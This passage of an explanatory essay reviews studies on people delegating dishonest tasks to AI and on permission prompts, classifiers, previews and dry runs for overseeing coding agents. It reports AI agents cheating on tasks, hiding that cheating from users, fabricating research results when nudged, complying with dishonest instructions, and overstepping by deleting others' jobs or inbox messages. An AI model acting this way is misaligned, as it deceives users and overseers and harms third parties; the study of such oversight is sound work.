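Köbis and colleagues think people cheated more with the training data and the dial because these let them benefit without explicitly telling the machine to lie. Engelmann and colleagues object that the interfaces differed in too many ways to establish this. They therefore gave all 788 participants the dial and varied only the information shown with it. Half could first try each setting and see which numbers the program would report for ten example rolls. Separately, half saw the dial's ends labelled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating"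 instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| What participants saw | Chose full honesty | Chose maximum cheating | Average bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preview | 22% | 24% | 48p |
| Preview | 20% | 27% | 49p |
| "Accuracy" and "profit" | 11% | 31% | 51p |
| "Honesty" and "cheating" | 30% | 20% | 46p |

The preview made no significant difference to honesty, even though people used it. They looked at 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 without it, and predicted their earnings more accurately. This counts against the idea that people cheated with the dial mainly because they couldn't tell what it would do. The result is also discouraging for consequence previews, though this one showed only the false reports and their total, not anyone who lost out because of them.

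Participants cheated less with the new labels, which said "cheating" instead of "profit". An honest report paid 35p, and the average bonus above that amount fell from 16p to 11p, or by about a third. People who saw the original labels considered a high setting more acceptable and rated themselves as more honest, although they cheated more. They may have used the word "profit" as an excuse, or sincerely thought that a paid game allowed a high setting. A designer can use the plainer word in either case. But 70% of participants still moved the dial away from full honesty when it said "cheating".

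### Instructions in plain language

Most people now instruct AI systems by typing, so they can be blunt or vague. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people report die rolls themselves and write instructions for a human agent and for an AI. By the participants' own account, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules and far below the 85% with the dial. People therefore seem less tempted to cheat when they type instructions than when they set a dial that offers them profit.

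Some participants only hinted that they wanted the agent to cheat. Scientific American quotes one who asked it to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent readers thought 25% of the instructions asked for partial cheating, while the people who wrote them said this of only 10%. The readers may have been too suspicious, or the writers may have preferred not to admit what they wanted.

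People did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more than they asked the human agents to, but the AI complied more often. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them extra for doing what the writer wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute, these people fully complied with 42% of the openly dishonest instructions, while the AI model GPT-4 complied with 93%. Many of the human agents reported the true rolls instead and gave up the extra pay. Both humans and GPT-4 followed more than 96% of the honest instructions.

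If 100 people ask for a lie, replacing human assistants with GPT-4 raises the number of lies from 42 to 93, even if nobody becomes less honest. The result held when the researchers gave the AI instructions written for humans and gave humans instructions written for the AI, so different wording doesn't explain it.

### Reminders and prohibitions

The researchers then tried to make the AI models refuse, using three messages of increasing firmness:

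- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity;
- a specific reminder that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is dishonest;
- a prohibition on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances.

Researchers placed each of three messages either in the hidden system instructions that a company gives a model or at the end of the user's request. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. With no message, Llama complied with 79% of 55 openly dishonest requests and the others with 98%. GPT-4 mostly refused when given any of the messages in either position. The other three models still mostly complied, except when the prohibition came at the end of the user's request.

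As with honesty oaths, naming the particular lie worked better than appealing to general values. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, points out in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that someone who wants to cheat has no reason to add a prohibition against that lie. The company could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to know in advance which lie to forbid. This is feasible for a tool that only files expense claims but much harder for a general-purpose agent.

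All four models are now old, and newer ones differ widely. *CheatBench* (2026) tested whether nine AI agents would cheat on tasks, and their overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit their own work could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. These rates aren't comparable with those of Köbis and colleagues because the agents were not obeying a dishonest user.

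A user can benefit from an AI agent's cheating without having hinted at it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), AI agents worked on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Pressure increased the odds of cheating by 76%. A "guardian cue" (in criminology, a guardian is someone whose presence discourages an offence) seemed to lower the odds by 40%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Across three models, the agents clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of 264 cases of cheating.

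An ordinary-sounding goal can also lead a machine to report false results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers gave the agents Claude Code and Codex a published paper with its data and code, and nudged them towards confirming its results, for example by asking for "alternative defensible approaches" and the version closest to the original. When an analysis could not be completed, both agents correctly said so under neutral instructions, but after the nudge they made up plausible results using numbers from the paper. A researcher who wrote such a prompt might not know that the results were false, or might prefer not to check.

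### From die rolls to people who can be hurt

The die-roll game is cheap to run and easy to score, but a liar could gain at most 25 cents, and only a research budget lost money. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which people who cheated in such games were also more likely to dodge fares or deceive customers. These studies support using the game to identify dishonest people, but they don't show that an interface that changes behaviour in the game would change it by a similar amount when a lie could make someone lose their home.

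The fourth study used the tax game from Zickfeld's study of honesty oaths, in which underreporting income takes money from a more sympathetic victim, the Red Cross. Participants intended the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Human agents complied with 26% of the openly dishonest instructions and GPT-4 with 61%, both lower rates than in the die-roll game. Adding a prohibition to the user's request was again the most effective safeguard.

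However, everyone in the tax study wrote instructions in plain language rather than using a dial, so the largest effect in the project comes only from a game without a visible victim. The researchers also had to leave out 257 of 993 people whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the reporting task.

Other experiments included people who could lose or benefit, with mixed results. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let participants divide $10 between themselves and another person. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although it took them longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. Because participants chose whether to involve it, those who did may have differed from the rest to begin with. However, participants who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so those who used it weren't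 simply the selfish ones.

RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis that found the opposite in a similar game. People chose more generously when they delegated to AI than when they played themselves. In three other games, where both players' choices affected the outcome, delegating made people less cooperative. These are first results without published figures, but they are a reason not to assume that delegation always makes people more selfish.

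People may also delegate to avoid a painful choice, even when they have nothing to gain. Hüholt and Szech (*Trusting machines with morality*, 2026) asked people to choose between a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven, and paid out one in ten of the donations in their main experiments. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants delegated the choice more often when they could give it to an AI than to another person, although they knew nothing about how the AI would decide. They also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it. This looks like the kind of moral buffer Cummings described, since people seem to have convinced themselves to trust the machine when that was convenient.

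### What a launch screen could ask

Vague controls let users deny what they wanted. Today's agents add to this because they take loosely worded requests and decide how to carry them out, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out. Köbis recommends limiting instructions that state only a goal, especially in finance, healthcare and law enforcement.

A launch screen could ask which methods the agent may use and describe the doubtful ones plainly. For example, a landlord's pricing tool could replace a dial marked "maximise revenue" with a question about whether it may coordinate rents with competing landlords. To allow this, the landlord would have to say yes to something that sounds like price-fixing. But nobody can list every possible method in advance, so questions like this suit narrow tools best.

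None of the experiments described here tested the effect of asking users how the machine should reach their goal by adding that question to an otherwise identical screen. Nor did any vary whether the screen named an affected person or reminded users that they were responsible. The rules interface comes closest to requiring users to state the means. The tax game told everyone about the Red Cross, so its results can't show what effect naming the charity had. A trial could give people the same agent and task, randomly add one of these three elements or a neutral sentence to the screen, and measure both what users ask for and how much the other person loses.

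Vagueness may protect users' opinion of themselves better than their reputation. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. But Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome when the decision-maker had delegated to a machine rather than to a person.

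In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. They considered the human better able to foresee the result, even though the AI did the hacking. Written instructions that specify the method give an investigator similar evidence of what the user foresaw. Rahwan notes that an investigator can't tell from a log showing only "maximize my profit" whether the user wanted the machine to cheat. There is little doubt when the user wrote a rule to report every 3 as a 5. Requiring explicit rules won't stop everyone from cheating, since about a quarter of the people who had to write them still wrote dishonest ones, but it makes blaming the machine afterwards much harder.

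## Approval requests and previews in tools that launch AI agents

After writing the instructions, a user may leave an AI agent to work for hours. Most tools that launch agents show some or all of the following:

- a *task box*, which holds the instructions;
- a *plan* of the steps the agent intends to take, which the user can accept, edit or reject;
- *permission prompts*, each asking the user to approve one action before it runs;
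- a *log* of what the agent has done;
- a *result*, such as finished files and a short summary.

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, is the best-documented example. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that the tool asks permission to run commands, edit files, and read files outside the folder where it started. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default as deliberately cautious, with a prompt for every command and file change.

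These screens may not show the people an action affects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague. An approval prompt would have shown the user a command and the name of a job. If the user had approved the deletion, a colleague who owned the job would have found out when the work disappeared.

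Prompts can also hide what will happen to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

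The task box and the result have weaknesses too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A permission prompt is safer than such an instruction if separate software blocks the action until the user answers. Claude Code can use an evaluator to decide whether the agent has met a goal. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this evaluator judges only what appears in the conversation and doesn't run commands or open files. It can therefore accept that a vague goal such as "finish the project" has been met just because the agent says so.

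### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on permission prompts. Claude Code users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans they saw.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making *auto mode* the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the actions the agent attempts, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following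 week for the same plans.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. The classifier judged the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

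| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands the classifier missed.

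The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the habituation found with other warnings, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, some of the drop may come from comparing different people, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

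The 97% approval rate is poor evidence that people approve commands without reading them but think hard about plans. Most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a perfectly careful user might have approved even more. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people noticed dangers, because someone can reject a plan for being clumsy, using the wrong software or misunderstanding the request. Anthropic doesn't break the rejections down by reason.

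The 13.6% catch rate is better evidence, because the testers did approve commands they should have refused. But they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test could do damage. A programmer with years of work stored on the computer might read more closely. The testers also saw only commands, so the result can't show how people would respond to a prompt that named someone who would be hurt.

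### How far to trust the automatic reviewer

Anthropic built the classifier, ran the comparison and sells the product, which is more useful to customers if they can leave it running. The classifier's 89% also comes from clearly dangerous commands, while real mistakes are often less obvious. It missed 17% (about nine) of the 52 real cases Anthropic had earlier collected in which Claude did more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

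In its August article, Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If people followed similar advice, the manual sessions would have contained more work where serious harm was possible. Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the comparison if the safety system flags harmless sessions more often in one mode than the other.

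For many users, though, the realistic alternative to automatic review is no review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For these users, a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement. Anthropic's engineers wrote that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

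Automatic review could also become a moral buffer, because a user whose agent harms someone can point out that the classifier allowed the action. But some of the classifier's rules protect outsiders whether or not the user feels anything for them. By default, it blocks changes to shared resources and to jobs the agent didn't create, which covers the colleague in the earlier example.

### When people do refuse

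Yan's independent experiment gives a more favourable picture of human reviewers. Its 113 participants, all US residents who didn't work in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

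One group had to approve every action, and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. It blocked 39.6%.

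These refusal rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, so people could tell what they were approving. But the difference can't be credited to the wording alone, because there were at most 18 prompts and more than a third of the actions went too far, so participants had less time to get used to approving and more reason to be suspicious.

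Yan's figures also understate how sensibly people responded. One of the seven actions was phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people who saw every prompt, 88% approved the call, which few people would consider a serious mistake. Excluding that call, this group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

The poor result for people who wrote their own rules is harder to explain. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved more of the requests than the other groups did. Part of the reason is that people who chose "never" saw no prompt, so they couldn't refuse one, but this can't explain the whole result. For the travel insurance, 19 of the 31 people who saw a prompt approved it. Even if the other four in the group had seen a prompt and refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% among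 those who had to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already protected themselves. Yan also added some participants only to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those in the group that blocked least. A designer would therefore have learned little from a satisfaction survey about which version protected people.

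Some products also give users less control than their settings suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial products often made users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could hardly see or adjust. When Michael and Roesner set an email tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the chatbot still created a draft without asking. A draft does no harm until someone sends it, but a user who trusts that label may not watch for the next action. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, users had to approve every action covered by a permission and couldn't approve any in advance.

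### Previews of what an action will do

Showing people more about an agent's actions seems to help them refuse harmful ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name looked harmless, but the file contained the full invoices.

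Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
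| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The sentence on the last screen said the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. It didn't call this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the original limits. Unsafe approvals were an adjusted 7.9 points lower with the last screen than with the one before it, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts.

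This looks more promising than the preview in the die-roll experiments, which didn't reduce cheating. The most likely reason is that those participants profited from the false reports, while these volunteers were trying to enforce a limit. A preview can help people who would object to the outcome, but it doesn't give people who want that outcome a new reason to object.

Half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe, which would be very unusual in real work. If only 1 in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, then for each additional unsafe action they stopped by using the fullest screen instead of the short description, users would spend about 15 more hours reading and refuse about 190 more legitimate requests. The second number is very uncertain because it comes from a difference of seven decisions out of 120. By the cost-benefit rule for confirmation steps,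 the fullest screen makes sense only for actions that could do a lot of damage.

### Dry runs

The agent's description in a preview may be wrong, and even the exact command may not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project has a file that defines what the command deletes.

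They built a tool that finds out by running the command first:

1. The tool saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no connection to the internet.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which protected files the command read and whether it tried to contact another computer.
3. An AI reviewer compares a short report of these effects with what the user asked for.
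4. If the reviewer approves, the tool keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested the tool on 102 tasks in which a program that the user had asked the agent to run would also destroy a file. Each task had a twin in which the program was harmless. The table compares the same reviewer with different information:

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
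| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus an AI model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in the dry run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction led to slightly fewer harmful outcomes than the dry run (four against eight), but only because it made the reviewer suspicious of nearly everything. With the prediction, the reviewer blocked three in five harmless commands, and few people would keep using a tool that did that. The dry run let the reviewer tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

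In a separate set of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode, and 6.7% with the dry run. This is independent evidence that a lot of harm still occurs with auto mode. However, Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result may not hold for the version Anthropic sells.

No person read the reports in these tests. A programmer who saw that a database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes would probably want to know why, but other users might not see what it meant. For them, the tool would need to translate the change into something like "this deletes three tables of customer records". A dry run can also show that a message would go to 400 people, but it can't show how they will react, including whether any of them will lose sleep over it.

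### Plans, selective questions and undo

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that combines several of these designs. Before starting a web task, the agent proposes a plan that the user can rewrite. The developers have marked each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent needs the user's approval for every action marked "always", such as uploading a file, but not for those marked "never", such as scrolling. An AI judge decides whether to ask the user about the rest.

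In a study with 12 people, participants often edited the plans, usually to fit their own preferences. This supports the suspicion that people reject plans for reasons other than safety. It also shows why a plan can hold their attention, since they already have opinions about what it covers. But participants didn't always intervene when they watched the agent work. One noticed that it was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

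Participants wanted the agent to ask before paying, sending an email or subscribing to something. Half of them thought it didn't need to ask before putting an item in a shopping basket, which is sensible, since the user can take the item out again. The study was too small to show whether fewer questions led to better answers. Yan's results don't suggest that they do, since the automatic reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 but people blocked no more of the unrequested actions. A session of a few minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter.

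Some people at companies that use AI agents already require approval when an agent's work involves other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article that Anthropic published to promote the feature, describes a manager at Garner Health who stopped auto mode from approving Slack messages and emails to others, and an engineer at Nuro who returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. These examples describe individual habits and don't show that fewer people were hurt. But contact with others is a useful point at which to require approval, because the person who receives a message never agreed to deal with the agent.

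A rule like this blocks by default, so it protects outsiders even if the user never checks on the agent. If it had covered public posts, the one about Scott Shambaugh would have stayed unpublished until the operator approved it, even though he was paying no attention.

Users value undo as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could reverse it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. But as with hospital orders, someone has to notice the mistake before they can undo it. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent what it has changed after each command and lets it reverse the changes. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 where it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. On the larger set of tasks, 21.2% ended in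 harm, no better than with no approval step, partly because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it. The same is true of messages to other people.

### An agent that emails 5,000 customers

Suppose a software company is raising its prices, and a manager tells an agent to email all 5,000 customers with their new monthly price. With invented numbers, the customers fall into these groups:

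| Customers | Number | Current price per account | Price in the email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard customers | 4,700 | $20 | $22 |
| Charities with an old discount | 260 | $10 | $22 |
| Customers whose current price is missing from the agent's list | 40 | Unknown | $22 |

The last 40 have contracts that fix their price for another year, so their emails are wrong. The emails to the charities are correct, but the manager has forgotten about the discount and doesn't realise that their price will more than double.

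If the tool asks the manager to approve each email separately, 5,000 prompts at five seconds each take about seven hours. If the manager catches 5% of the errors, as the testers did after 50 prompts, 38 of the 40 wrong emails go out. The manager sees every customer's name, but only for a few seconds, and each looks much like the last. No single email shows that most of the increase for charities comes from losing a discount.

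In a **plan**, the agent proposes to load the customer list, set the new price, write the emails and send them on Friday night. The manager can read this in a minute and might object to the timing or ask whether $22 applies to everyone. But the plan wouldn't show that 40 prices are missing, because the agent hasn't opened the list yet.

**Preview of the largest price increases.** The agent writes all 5,000 emails but can't send them. A separate program compares them with the company's billing records and shows the manager the table above, followed by a list of the customers with the largest increases. The list starts with a food bank whose monthly bill for 30 accounts will rise from $300 to $660. The preview also shows that the program couldn't find a current price for 40 customers.

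The company could use the plan and the preview together and drop the individual prompts. It could also have the manager enter the expected number of customers before the agent builds its list, so that the program can stop if the numbers don't match. The evidence for each choice varies in strength:

| Choice | Finding that supports it | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No prompt for each email | Testers' catch rate fell to about 5% after 50 prompts (Anthropic) | A manager may care more about real customers |
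| A plan before the work starts | Users rejected 39% of plans, and participants in the *Magentic-UI* study often edited them | Neither result shows that people spot harm to others |
| A check of the actual emails | A dry run let a reviewer tell dangerous commands from harmless ones (Wu and colleagues) | The reviewer was an AI model |
| One summary of the combined effect | People approved fewer unsafe requests with fuller information (Hossain and colleagues) | The benefit of the summary itself is uncertain |
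| The amount each customer loses | Oaths that named the loss to the Red Cross made people more honest | The company gains from the price rise |
| Entering the expected number | Retyping a patient's details prevented more errors than a click | The manager may not know the number |

Sending a small test batch first would act as a partial undo, because customers could complain before the rest of the emails went out. It would also give the people affected a say, which none of the screens does. But a random batch of 50 has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 40 wrong emails. It has about a 93% chance of including a charity, although the charity might not complain in time. A test batch would therefore work better as an addition to the program's check of all 5,000 emails than as a replacement for it.

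Apparently nobody has published a test of agent previews that draw attention to the people an action would harm. Yan's prompts named recipients, and Hossain's best screen stated what would happen to a file, but neither study compared a screen that showed someone being harmed with one that gave the same facts without the person. Hossain and colleagues' design could test this with just one more screen that named the suppliers whose invoices the auditor was about to receive.

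Until someone runs such a test, the preview looks more likely to help the 40 customers with fixed prices than the food bank. The manager doesn't want to send wrong emails and will stop them on seeing the mistake. The food bank's increase may also surprise the manager, who may keep the discount or phase it out. But the company earns an extra $360 a month if the manager does nothing, so, as in the die-roll game, seeing the consequences may not be enough to make the manager act.
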